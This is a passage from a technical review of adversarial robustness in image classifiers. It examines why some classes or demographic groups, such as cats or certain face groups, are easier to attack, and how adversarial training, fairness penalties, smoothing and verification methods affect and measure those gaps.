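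All of this concerns the population as a whole. Zhang, Peng and Yang do not compare groups, and the same total susceptibility could be spread evenly or fall almost entirely on one subgroup. A group with more of these switches seems likely to be more susceptible, but that is an inference. "Worst case" also means that some distribution in the family is this susceptible, and the distribution of photographs may not be. The density assumption matters a great deal because it rules out empty space between the classes. If the gap were wide enough, a boundary could run through the middle and no input would be within reach. Zhang, Peng and Yang leave open whether their measure of susceptibility helps to explain how neural networks behave.

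*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that proofs of unavoidable vulnerability usually assume that each class is spread smoothly over the input space. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in part of that space, and guaranteeing one also requires the classes to be well separated. Testing whether the full distribution of natural images meets these conditions is generally intractable.

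*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a more optimistic result for small attack budgets ε. If a classifier can take any shape, the most robust boundary lies within a distance of order √ε or ε of the boundary with the lowest clean error, depending on how regular the lowest-error boundary is. Defending against a small attack therefore doesn't require moving the best boundary far, though many inputs may still be close enough to it to attack.

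### How far real networks are from the best classifier

The main reply to the data-based view is that real networks are far from these limits. If so, a limit on the best classifier does little to explain why an actual network is weak on a particular group.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue the opposite. Some pictures are ambiguous, like a photograph that seems to show a cat but could be the back of a dog. Robustness requires a classifier to give all of an image's near neighbours the same answer, which in effect increases the overlap between classes. They estimate that on CIFAR-10 no classifier can be provably robust and correct on more than 67.49% of images. The best method had reached 62.84% by 2023, which would leave little room for improvement.

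The estimate depends on how well they reconstructed each class's distribution from a few thousand images in 3,072 dimensions. Measurements on the images themselves show no such overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched the CIFAR-10 training set for the closest pair of images from different classes. Even those two differed by 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. A boundary halfway between them would be more than three times that distance from both. The closest test and training images from different classes were just as far apart.

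Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are separated like this, assigning each input to the nearest class gives perfect accuracy and robustness. At the usual budget, every class would then have zero robust error, so there would be no gap between classes to explain. They note that the proof requires all possible images to be separated by class, not just those in the sample. Standard datasets are also quite clean, so they mostly lack pictures like the ambiguous cat.

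Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, compared trained networks with the best possible classifier. Two images from different classes conflict if an attacker could turn both into the same picture, because no classifier can then be reliably right about both. From all the conflicts in a dataset, they computed the lowest robust error any classifier could have. For 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships, this minimum was close to zero at an attack strength where an adversarially trained network still failed on about 60%. Larger networks helped only slightly. The calculation covers a fixed set of images, though, and a classifier that handles those perfectly could still do badly on new ones.

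Richardson and Weiss avoided that limitation because they knew the distribution behind their synthetic images. On all 15 of their evenly spread datasets, 12 of faces and 3 of digits, the best possible classifier was robust but the trained network was not. When the task was to tell smiling faces from others, an attacker needed an average change of 3.14 to fool the best classifier but only 0.86 to fool the network. Training on up to a million images didn't significantly help, and neither did making the network wider or deeper. To fool a support vector machine with a radial kernel, an older method that compares each input with training examples, an attacker needed a change of 2.23, even though it was trained on the same data as the network.

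This is strong evidence that training leaves networks much easier to fool than the data requires, at least on these datasets. But the data could still cause the differences between groups. These comparisons average over classes, so they don't show whether a network falls equally far short of the best classifier on every group, or furthest short on the groups that are most spread out or closest to their neighbours. In the second case, the data would determine which groups are weak, even though a better classifier could protect them all.

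## The view that the training objective moves the boundary towards some groups

The training objective is usually the average loss over all training examples, which can fall even as one group's errors rise. On this view, training moves the boundary towards the groups whose errors raise the average least, which leaves them easier to attack. The argument mostly concerns adversarial training, the most widely used defence against evasion attacks.

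### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. Adversarial training minimises the loss that remains after an attacker has done their worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss and δ for the change to the image. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change within the budget ε that raises the loss most while the network stays fixed. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss low on those altered images.

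Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The trainer then updates the network on the altered images, with their original labels, and repeats the attack on the updated network.

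If the loss simply counted errors, the objective would be the average robust error,

$$\sum_k p_k\, R_{\text{rob},k}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the data in class k and $R_{\text{rob},k}$ is that class's robust error. Suppose two classes are equally common. A change that lowers one class's robust error by 3 points and raises the other's by 2 points counts as progress. Ordinary training makes the same kind of trade with clean errors. The difference is that adversarial training also counts correctly classified examples within reach of the boundary as errors, so the best trade may be a different one.

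### What adversarial training did to cats and cars

Xu and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in both ways, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value in the adversarial version. The table below shows their results for six of the ten classes. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of correctly classified images that the attack could still make the network misclassify.

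| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | Correct images the attack fools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 73% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% | 68% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% | 59% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 54% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 37% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 30% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points on cats and only 4.3 on cars. It also lowered robust error, which started at 100% for both classes, by 17.3 points on cats and 65.7 on cars. The classes are equally large, so rarity can't explain these differences. Poor accuracy on cats doesn't fully explain the gap in robust error either. The last column shows that even among correctly classified images, far more cats than cars are close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed.

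Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns with a wider network, with L2 attacks, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. They also saw them with randomized smoothing, a defence that has a mathematical guarantee and does not train on attacked images in the same way. They conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder. However, clean error under ordinary training only roughly predicts which classes will suffer. On SVHN, the digits 0 and 6 both had a clean error of 3.6% under ordinary training, but adversarial training raised it to 8.8% for 0 and 13.3% for 6.

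Adversarial training made the network worse at classifying clean images in general. This can explain part of the wider gap in clean error between cats and cars, because a general decline widens gaps measured in percentage points. The error on cars more than tripled too. The network misclassified 6.3 times as large a share of cats as of cars after ordinary training and 5.7 times after adversarial training, so the relative gap in clean error shrank slightly. The robust errors cannot show whether adversarial training created the difference in boundary distance, because the ordinarily trained network failed on every image at this budget.

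A cleaner test keeps the network and the data the same and varies the objective. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty with an adjustable weight to the ordinary loss when an attack changes the network's output. Xu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that raising this weight from 1 to 6 increased the average clean error by 5.0 points and the worst class's by 7.9. It reduced the average robust error by 8.4 points and the worst class's by 7.1. The worst class therefore lost more clean accuracy than the average and gained slightly less robustness.

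Benz, Zhang and colleagues found the same widening in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020). For a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the weakest class was about 9 points below the average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. "Cat" was again the most vulnerable class.

Benz and colleagues nevertheless trace the gap mainly to the data. They compared how far each class's accuracy lay above or below the average in different networks, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns. On CIFAR-10, the score was above 0.93 for every pair of network designs, and above 0.97 when they changed only the training settings. On ImageNet, an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one also had similar patterns, though accuracy differed more between classes in the adversarially trained one. They suggest that classes such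 as cats and dogs are weak because these classes share features, in which case adversarial training would amplify an existing weakness.

They also changed the objective directly, raising the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and lowering the weight of the others after each pass through the data. In adversarial training, this cut the worst class's shortfall in clean accuracy from about 30 points to about 10 and raised accuracy on attacked cat images by about 7 points. The objective evidently affects how errors are distributed among the classes, but this change also reduced overall accuracy under attack from 48.8% to 40.2%.

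Shah and colleagues found that, among networks trained by other teams, those with higher overall robustness scores tended to have larger differences between their strongest and weakest classes. That fits the idea that training for average robustness helps some classes less than others. But they measured the difference as the highest class score minus the lowest, which would also grow if every class's score rose by the same proportion.

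### Why the threshold moves towards the spread-out class

Xu and colleagues used their two-class model to test whether the gap is only a by-product of lower accuracy. In the earlier example, class A had a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, class B had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold with the lowest average clean error was about −0.34. The attacker can again move every input by up to 0.5.

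The attacker's best move is always the same: push members of A to the right and members of B to the left. Minimising the robust error is therefore the same as minimising the clean error for two bell curves whose means are 0.5 closer to the middle, at −1.5 and 1.5. The best threshold is again where the two curves are equally high, which gives

$$3t^2 + 15t + 6.75 - 8 \ln 2 = 0$$

and t is about −0.08. The boundary has moved away from the compact class A and towards the spread-out class B.

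This happens because the members of A are tightly packed. At the old threshold, the attacker can just reach members of A at −0.84 and members of B at 0.16. Class A's curve is about 0.20 high at −0.84, and class B's is about 0.13 high at 0.16. Moving the threshold slightly to the right therefore protects about three members of A for every two members of B that it exposes. Further moves to the right continue to protect more members than they expose until the threshold reaches −0.08.

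The move to that point lowers robust error from 12.3% to about 7.8% for A and raises it from 17.9% to about 21.5% for B. Clean error falls from 4.8% to 2.8% for A and rises from 12.1% to 14.9% for B. Average clean error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 to 12.1 points. In this model, at least, a general loss of accuracy can't explain the wider gap.

Moving the threshold also reverses the robustness bias between the classes. At the old threshold, 7.8% of A's correctly classified members were within the attacker's reach, compared with 6.6% of B's. At the new threshold, the shares were 5.2% and 7.7%.

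Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues covers the general case. In the notation of their Theorem 1, where K is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and with a budget of ε per feature, the clean errors of the linear classifier with the lowest robust error are

$$\text{error}_A = \Phi\Big(b - K\sqrt{b^2 + q} - \frac{\sqrt{D}\,\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big), \qquad \text{error}_B = \Phi\Big(\sqrt{b^2 + q} - Kb - \frac{\sqrt{D}\,\epsilon}{K\sigma}\Big)$$

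$$b = \frac{2\sqrt{D}\,(\mu - \epsilon)}{(K^2 - 1)\,\sigma}$$

as long as ε is smaller than μ. Here q is the same as in Theorem 1, and b is that theorem's a with both means moved towards the middle by ε. A corollary states that, compared with the classifier that has the lowest clean error, this one always has a lower clean error on the compact class and a higher one on the spread-out class.

If K is 1, the two classes are equally spread out, and the best threshold is midway between them for any perturbation budget. So in this model, adversarial training can only enlarge a difference already in the data.

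### Equal clean errors pull the boundary the other way

A trainer who wants to treat the two classes equally might require the same clean error for both. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* that this requirement moves the threshold in the opposite direction and makes the whole classifier easier to attack.

In the running example, the two classes have equal clean errors when the threshold is the same number of standard deviations from both means. At −2/3, it is 1.33 standard deviations from each, and both clean errors are 9.1%. But moving the threshold there brings it closer to the tightly packed members of A and raises the average robust error to 17.1%.

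The table compares four aims for the same two classes with an attack budget of 0.5. The second row, where the aim is equal robust errors, was added for comparison.

| Aim | Threshold | Clean error, A and B | Robust error, A and B | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal clean errors | −0.67 | 9.1%, 9.1% | 20.2%, 13.9% | 17.1% |
| Equal robust errors | −0.50 | 6.7%, 10.6% | 15.9%, 15.9% | 15.9% |
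| Lowest average clean error | −0.34 | 4.8%, 12.1% | 12.3%, 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Lowest average robust error | −0.08 | 2.8%, 14.9% | 7.8%, 21.5% | 14.6% |

The data and the shape of the boundary are the same in every row, so the aim alone determines where the boundary goes and which class an attacker can fool more often. Class A is weaker under attack when the aim is equal clean errors, but class B is much weaker when the aim is the lowest average robust error.

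Tran and colleagues proved that these thresholds always fall in the same order for two equally common bell-curve classes whose spreads do not differ too much. From left to right, they are the threshold with equal clean errors, the one with the lowest clean error and the one with the lowest robust error, though neighbouring thresholds can coincide. With the means and budget used here, the proof covers any K up to 7. Increasing a penalty for unequal errors gradually moves the threshold until the errors are equal.

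They link fairness to robustness through the average distance to the boundary. When two equally common classes have equal error rates, half of all inputs fall on each side of the threshold, so the threshold is the median of the whole dataset. The median is the point with the smallest average distance to the data. The threshold with equal clean errors is therefore the closest to the data, on average, of all the thresholds between the two means.

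That average includes misclassified inputs, for which a short distance is no disadvantage. Comparing robust errors directly is more informative and supports the same conclusion in this model.

Tran and colleagues conclude that fairness and robustness are impossible to achieve together in this task. That is true if fairness means equal clean error, as they define it. In the table's second row, both classes have the same robust error, which is only 1.3 points above the lowest possible average. The classes still differ in clean error, but a trainer who mainly cares about equal protection from attack would face a much milder conflict.

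### The same conflict in networks that classify faces

Tran and colleagues then tested deep networks on UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On UTKFace, the networks predicted either ethnicity or one of nine age bands. These labels also served as the groups, so the results are better evidence about classes than about subgroups within a class.

To make the networks fair, they added a penalty to the training objective:

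$$L_{\text{all}} + \lambda \sum_g \big|L_g - L_{\text{all}}\big|$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss of group g, $L_{\text{all}}$ is the average over everyone, and λ is the strength of the penalty. As λ increased, the differences between groups shrank and the overall clean error rose. On the ethnicity task, the networks with the penalty had boundary errors up to 9% larger than the network without it. The attack in these tests was R+FGSM, which takes a random step and then a single step in the direction that raises the loss.

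They also report that the average distance to the boundary fell sharply, but they used the softmax margin as a proxy instead of measuring that distance directly. Softmax converts a network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. The margin measures confidence, which can change while the boundary stays where it is. A fairness penalty that made the network less confident would therefore appear to shorten the distance. The attacks are better evidence that images became easier to push across the boundary.

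A further experiment combined the fairness penalty with adversarial training. A larger training budget reduced robust error at every penalty strength tested, so the penalty did not cancel the defence, though it did raise the clean error considerably. An earlier version of the paper, *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, also reports that the softmax margin grew with the training budget and shrank with the fairness penalty, as expected from the two-class model.

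Rivas and Frank (2026) found no such drawback in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. They trained two small models to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used adversarial training with and without a limit on the difference between the rates at which the models predicted high incomes for men and for women. With logistic regression, an attack overturned 2.4% of correct predictions without the limit and 1.9% with it. With a neural network, the figures were 3.3% and 3.0%. However, the limit lowered accuracy under attack, averaged over the two income classes, by 4.6 percentage points for logistic regression and 3.1 for the neural network.

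The two results are compatible. Rivas and Frank equalised the rate of positive predictions between two groups of people, while Tran and colleagues equalised errors between classes, and these requirements can move a boundary in different directions. The comparison shows that "fairness makes models easier to attack" is too broad a conclusion to draw from the two-class model.

### How the loss function adds to the problem

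The two-class model is based on the number of errors, but real training uses a loss that also depends on how wrong the network is. Tran and colleagues argue that this makes the conflict worse. Common losses have no upper limit, so a few examples far on the wrong side of the boundary can dominate a group's average, and a spread-out class has more such examples. A penalty that equalises average losses can then move the boundary further than equalising the number of errors would require.

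Their remedy is a bounded loss called the Ramp loss. For two classes labelled −1 and +1, it is

$$L_{\text{ramp}} = \min\big(1,\; \max(0,\; 1 - y f(x))\big)$$

where f(x) is positive when the model predicts +1. Suppose an example's correct label is +1. If its score is −0.5, the logarithmic loss, a common choice, is about 1.0, and if its score is −5, that loss is about 5.0. An exponential loss would rise from 1.6 to 148. The Ramp loss is 1 in both cases, so it comes close to simply counting errors.

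In the two-class model, a fair classifier with the Ramp loss had a lower robust error than one with either unbounded loss. On UTKFace, the Ramp loss reduced both the clean and the boundary errors of networks with a fairness penalty. Only the loss function changed, so these results are evidence that the objective plays a role. But a bounded loss can remove only the extra shift that comes from extreme examples. Even with a loss that counted errors exactly, requiring equal clean errors would still put the threshold at −0.67 in the example above.

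### How far the argument carries to deep networks

On a line, a threshold can move away from one class only by moving towards the other. A deep network's boundary is far less constrained. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, for instance, widened the margin around 100 chosen training images while changing it much less around others. The trade-off between classes in the proofs may therefore be much weaker in a real network.

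The one-dimensional model also implies that adversarial training should reduce clean error for the easier class, but in Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, clean error rose for all ten classes. They explain this in an appendix by adding many weak features to the model, each with a mean smaller than the attack budget. An ordinary classifier gains accuracy by combining these features, but a robust one has to ignore them because an attacker can reverse what each one indicates. Ignoring them raises clean error for both classes, and Xu and colleagues prove that the increase is larger for the spread-out class.

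Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, separated these effects more fully. Their two bell-curve classes have the same spread but different sizes, so neither is harder in the sense used by Xu and colleagues. Making the best linear classifier robust has two consequences for clean error:

- It usually changes which features the classifier relies on, which raises the error of both classes.
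- If one class is larger, it moves the boundary further towards the smaller one, which raises the smaller class's error and lowers the larger one's.

With a single feature there is only one direction to rely on, so just the effect of class size remains. Let the means be −η and η, let both standard deviations be 1, and let one class be R times as common as the other. The clean error of the robust classifier on the rarer class is

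$$\Phi\Big(-\eta + \frac{\ln R}{2(\eta - \epsilon)}\Big)$$

and the common class has a minus sign in place of the plus. Take η = 2 and R = 10. Raising the budget from 0 to 0.5 increases the rare class's error from 7.7% to 10.9% and reduces the common class's from 0.5% to 0.3%.

The effect can be large when there are many features. One of their examples has 4 features with a mean of 1 and 48 with a mean of 0.5, a budget of 0.75, and one class about 7.4 times as common as the other. The best ordinary classifier misclassifies less than 0.1% of each class. The most robust linear classifier has to ignore the 48 weak features, and it misclassifies half of the rare class but still less than 0.1% of the common class.

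These results depend on the shape of the bell curve, whose tails thin out very quickly. Hu and colleagues repeated part of the analysis for the Cauchy distribution, which looks similar near its centre but produces extreme values far more often. With this distribution, if one class is common enough, the best ordinary classifier and the best robust one both assign every input to it, so robustness does not change the gap. If the two classes' centres are far enough apart instead, robustness lowers the rare class's error and raises the common class's, which shrinks the gap.

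Their experiments also gave mixed results. For a linear classifier on MNIST, adversarial training widened the accuracy gap more as the imbalance between two classes grew, in line with the bell-curve theory. For a small neural network on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, the gap added by adversarial training almost disappeared when one class was five or ten times as common as the other. At those ratios, a network trained the ordinary way already misclassified nearly all of the smaller class. Hu and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 data was more scattered than the MNIST data, and they suspect that this explains the different results. These experiments measured clean accuracy, so they do not test whether robust errors become more unequal.

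Adversarial training may even help rare subgroups within a class. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied classifiers that can use two features: one that always indicates the correct class, and a misleading cue that usually matches it. A standard example is a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. The rare subgroups are waterbirds against land and land birds against water, and a classifier that relies on the background misclassifies them.

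To make the problem tractable, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier, used it to attack the training data once, and trained a new classifier on the result. With L2-bounded attacks, this generally lowered accuracy on test data in which all the subgroups were equally common. With L∞-bounded attacks, it could raise that accuracy if the cue was only moderately reliable or the true feature separated the classes more clearly than the cue did. Either kind of attack could lower it when the cue was both very reliable and easier to use than the true feature.

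The two attack budgets help explain this. An L∞ attack shifts every feature by the same amount, which removes a larger fraction of the weaker feature's signal. If that feature is the background, the new classifier relies on it less. An L2 attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier, so it does more damage to the feature the classifier already relies on most, which is often the true one.

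Wang and colleagues got similar results with ordinary adversarial training, which generates a new attack at every step. But they used linear classifiers and synthetic data with two features, because it is hard to measure in real photographs how clearly a feature separates the classes.

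## How the gap is measured, and whether the same groups are weak in every network

The data-based view predicts that the same groups are weak in every network. Testing this requires measuring the boundary distance d(x) for thousands of images in many networks. Nobody can compute that distance exactly for a large network, so researchers use substitutes, which sometimes give different results for which group is weaker.

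### Why the exact distance is out of reach

Most units in an image classifier work like switches, passing on a positive input and outputting zero otherwise. As long as the same switches stay on, the network is linear, and the distance formula for straight boundaries applies. But a change to the image can flip switches, and each pattern of on and off switches has its own linear formula. To prove that no change smaller than r alters the answer, a program has to rule out a different answer under every pattern an attacker could reach within r, and there can be about a billion of these if just thirty switches could be either on or off.

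*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that finding the largest safe radius is NP-complete. In practice, the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The most common substitute is an attack, because finding one harmful change is much easier than ruling them all out.

### Upper bounds from attacks

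If an attack finds an altered image that the network misclassifies, the boundary is at most that far away. DeepFool gets there by repeated linear approximation. The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the search as an optimisation problem. In the form given by Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, it looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\Big\{f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x+\delta),\; 0\Big\}$$

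The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as the correct class y has the highest score. If the weight α is too low, the attack stops before it reaches the boundary, and if it is too high, the attack makes a needlessly large change. The usual procedure is therefore to try about nine values of α, with 1,000 steps for each.

Both attacks can miss the shortest route to the boundary and so overestimate the distance. This can distort comparisons between groups, because an attack may overestimate some distances by a larger proportion than others. Suppose two groups both lie 0.2 from the boundary, and the attack finds changes of 0.22 for one and 0.30 for the other. The second group would look safer even though both are equally close to the boundary.

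### Lower bounds, but for a different model

Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. It replaces the network with a smoothed copy, whose answer is the class that the original network gives most often when someone adds random noise to the image. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. If the original network returns its favourite class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the copy's answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

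$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, R is about 0.32. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that nobody can do better from these probabilities alone: for any longer change, some network with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

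The guarantee covers only the copy. A perturbation of size 0.05 to the same image might change the original network's prediction, so R is not a lower bound on that network's distance to its decision boundary.

Smoothing also affects classes unequally. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that it shrinks a class's region when other classes enclose that region, because the noise carries inputs out of it. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on images with the same level of noise as the smoothing. The smoothed network correctly classified 67% of cats and 92% of cars at σ = 0.12, but 22% of cats and 68% of ships at σ = 1. In a network trained without noise, accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across the classes before smoothing. After smoothing at σ = 0.5, accuracy was zero for more than three quarters of the classes and 98% for one, because the smoothed network gave almost every image the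 same label. A gap between groups in a smoothed network may therefore come partly from the smoothing.

### Exact answers for three small networks

A complete verifier takes an image and a perturbation budget and, given enough time, either proves that no change within the budget alters the network's answer or finds one that does. Running it with larger and smaller budgets measures the distance to the decision boundary as precisely as needed. Bosman, Münz and colleagues did this in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* for three small MNIST networks, using 100 training images and 100 test images of each digit. They measured L∞ distances in steps of 0.002, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and allowed the verifier up to an hour per run. It ran out of time or memory in about 2% of cases.

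On test images, the distances of two digits in the same network differed significantly in 107 of 135 pairs, where chance alone would produce about seven. So gaps between classes are not just an artefact of attacks that work better on some classes.

For every digit, the distances also differed significantly between each pair of networks. These differences alone are little evidence of which digits are weak, because some networks were more robust in general. With a budget of 0.04, one kept 72% of its correct answers and another only 40%. But one network could be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit. Digits 2 and 9 had indistinguishable distances in one network but not in the other two. For digit 6, the images that were easy to attack in one network were often not the easy ones in another.

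Still, this doesn't establish that the weakest digit changes from one network to another. For example, two digits could lie 0.05 and 0.06 from the boundary in one network, and 0.04 and 0.07 in another. The first network is more robust on the first digit and less robust on the second, yet the first digit is weaker in both. The samples also differ slightly between networks because the study dropped misclassified images, and one network recognised only 83% of the 8s while the other two recognised 97%.

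A larger study by the same group, *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025), found that adversarial training significantly improved these distances in most cases. Exact measurement remains slow. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) sped it up for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by analysing similar images together, cutting the time from 24 hours to 6 in the best case. For the networks people use on photographs, attacks and smoothing are still the only practical options.

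### How far the substitutes agree

Nanda and colleagues used both attacks and smoothing to audit networks on five classification tasks: CIFAR-10, the narrow and broad classes of CIFAR-100, UTKFace and Adience. The tasks gave 151 groups, of which 130 are CIFAR classes and 13 are age bands, leaving only about eight defined by gender or ethnicity.

They summarised each group's curve $I_P(\tau)$ by the area under it, A(P), and compared that with the average area for the other groups:

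$$s(P) = \frac{A(P) - A(\text{others})}{A(\text{others})}$$

A negative value means that the group is less robust than the others. The area equals the group's average boundary distance when every misclassified member counts as zero. Like the curve, s(P) therefore depends on both accuracy and distance, so a group can get a negative value solely because the network misclassifies more of its members. This matters most for the face datasets, where the networks correctly classified only 66% to 71% of UTKFace images and 46% to 51% of Adience images.

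The agreement rates compare only the direction of the gap, meaning the sign of s(P):

| Comparison | Models | Same direction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool and exact distance | Exact distance from logistic regression only | 125 of 151 | 83% |
| Carlini-Wagner and exact distance | Exact distance from logistic regression only | 125 of 151 | 83% |
| Smoothing and exact distance | Exact distance from logistic regression only | 101 of 151 | 67% |
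| DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner | Five deep networks | 708 of 755 | 94% |

Two methods that guessed the direction at random would agree on about half of the 151 groups, give or take about six groups. All the rates are clearly higher than that. But a method could reach 67% by getting the direction right for only a third of the groups and guessing the rest, and 83% by getting two thirds right and guessing the rest. Even these fractions are slightly too high if most groups have gaps in the same direction, because chance agreement is then above 50%.

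The 83% also doesn't establish how accurate the attacks are on deep networks. DeepFool's linear approximation is exact for logistic regression, whose boundaries are flat, so if both sets of figures came from the same logistic regression, they should have agreed almost everywhere. But they disagreed on 26 groups, and the error in s(P) varied between groups with a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the attack figures came from deep networks, the comparison mixes the attack's error with real differences between the two models.

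The 94% comparison ran both attacks on the same five networks: AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and SqueezeNet. The comparison shows that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of attack. However, both attacks follow the slope of the network's scores, so they could both overestimate the distance for the same group.

Smoothing and the attacks agreed on the direction of the gap in roughly 80% of cases on Adience and 75% on UTKFace and CIFAR-10. On the 100 narrow classes of CIFAR-100, they agreed in only 54%, barely better than chance. Many of those classes probably differ so little in robustness that a small error reverses the direction. Nanda and colleagues advise against putting much weight on this comparison, since smoothing changes the model before measuring it.

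### Which faces were easier to attack

In every network tested on UTKFace, where the task was to predict one of five age bands, faces labelled "black" and faces aged 40 to 60 were less robust than the others, while faces labelled "asian" and children under 15 were more robust. People aged 15 to 25 and people over 60 were more robust than the rest in some networks and less robust in others. Even for the groups with consistent results, the size of the gap differed a lot between networks. This mixture of stable and unstable groups is the main reason Nanda and colleagues attribute the gap to both the data and the learned boundary.

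Gender made less difference. On Adience, logistic regression had only a slight gap for faces labelled "female". On UTKFace, it had a gap for faces labelled "black" but none for those labelled "female".

The data offer plausible explanations for the stable groups. A network can confuse faces aged 40 to 60 with the age band on either side, but it can confuse children under 15 only with the band above. The gap between ethnicities could also reflect age, since the group labelled "asian" would look more robust if more of its faces were children. Comparing ethnicities within each age band would settle this, but the audit analysed age and ethnicity separately.

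Nanda and colleagues also asked how early in training the gaps appear. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the gap already had the same direction as in the finished network in 637 of 755 cases (84%) under one attack and 621 (82%) under the other. Halfway through training, this was true in 671 and 665 cases.

Nanda and colleagues were surprised that so much was set so early. But the five networks had already been pre-trained on ImageNet. A simpler network trained from scratch on UTKFace had almost no gaps after its first epoch, when its answers were still close to random guesses. The researchers infer that pre-training brings in biases from ImageNet, which can persist through later training.

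That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that a pre-trained network already recognises useful features, so it learns the age task within one epoch and shows whatever gaps that task produces. The network trained from scratch ended up with the same stable weak groups, which suggests that ImageNet was not needed to create them. However, that network also had a different design from the other five, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pre-training. A better test would train the same design with and without ImageNet.

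### The GF-Score study

A different substitute needs no attack at all. In April 2026, Shah and colleagues applied their GF-Score to 22 attack-resistant networks from RobustBench, 17 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. The score builds on the GREAT Score of Li and colleagues, which gives each image x with correct class y the value

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \cdot \max\Big\{p_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

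where $p_k(x)$ is the network's confidence in class k, between 0 and 1. A misclassified image scores 0, and the highest possible score is about 1.25. The GREAT Score is the average over all images, and the GF-Score study averages within each class instead.

"Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and "dog" in the other four, where the two were nearly tied (at most 0.015 apart). "Automobile" scored highest in ten networks, "horse" in five and "truck" in two. Cat is also among the weakest classes under attack. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) names cat and deer as the most vulnerable classes of an 18-layer network under a 100-step attack, and Xu and colleagues found that the same two ranked lowest after adversarial training.

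The substitute measures disagree about which class is the next weakest. The confidence-based score was lower for dogs than for deer in 13 of the 17 networks. In Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained network, however, the robust error was higher on deer, even though the clean error was higher on dogs. The confidence-based score may reflect how hard a class is to recognise as well as how close it lies to the boundary. The different norms could also contribute, since the 17 networks were built to resist L2 attacks and Xu and colleagues' table is for L∞ attacks.

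Whether more robust networks have larger gaps between classes depends on the measure. The difference between the highest and lowest class score, which ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 on CIFAR-10, tends to rise with the overall score. Relative to their average, however, the class scores were more even in the most robust networks. Shah and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It was between 0.11 and 0.14 in the five networks with the highest overall scores, and between 0.19 and 0.33 in the five with the lowest.

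Comparing two of the networks shows how much of this comes from confidence. Wu2020 and Augustin2020 are almost equally robust under attack: on the leaderboard, they still classify 73.7% and 72.9% of images correctly. On generated images, Li and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner attack had to change images by an average of 1.37 for Wu2020 and 1.29 for Augustin2020. Yet their overall scores in the GF-Score study are 0.11 and 0.49, and their gaps between classes are 0.11 and 0.43. This fourfold difference in the gap is hard to explain by the networks' boundaries.

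### What "certified" means here

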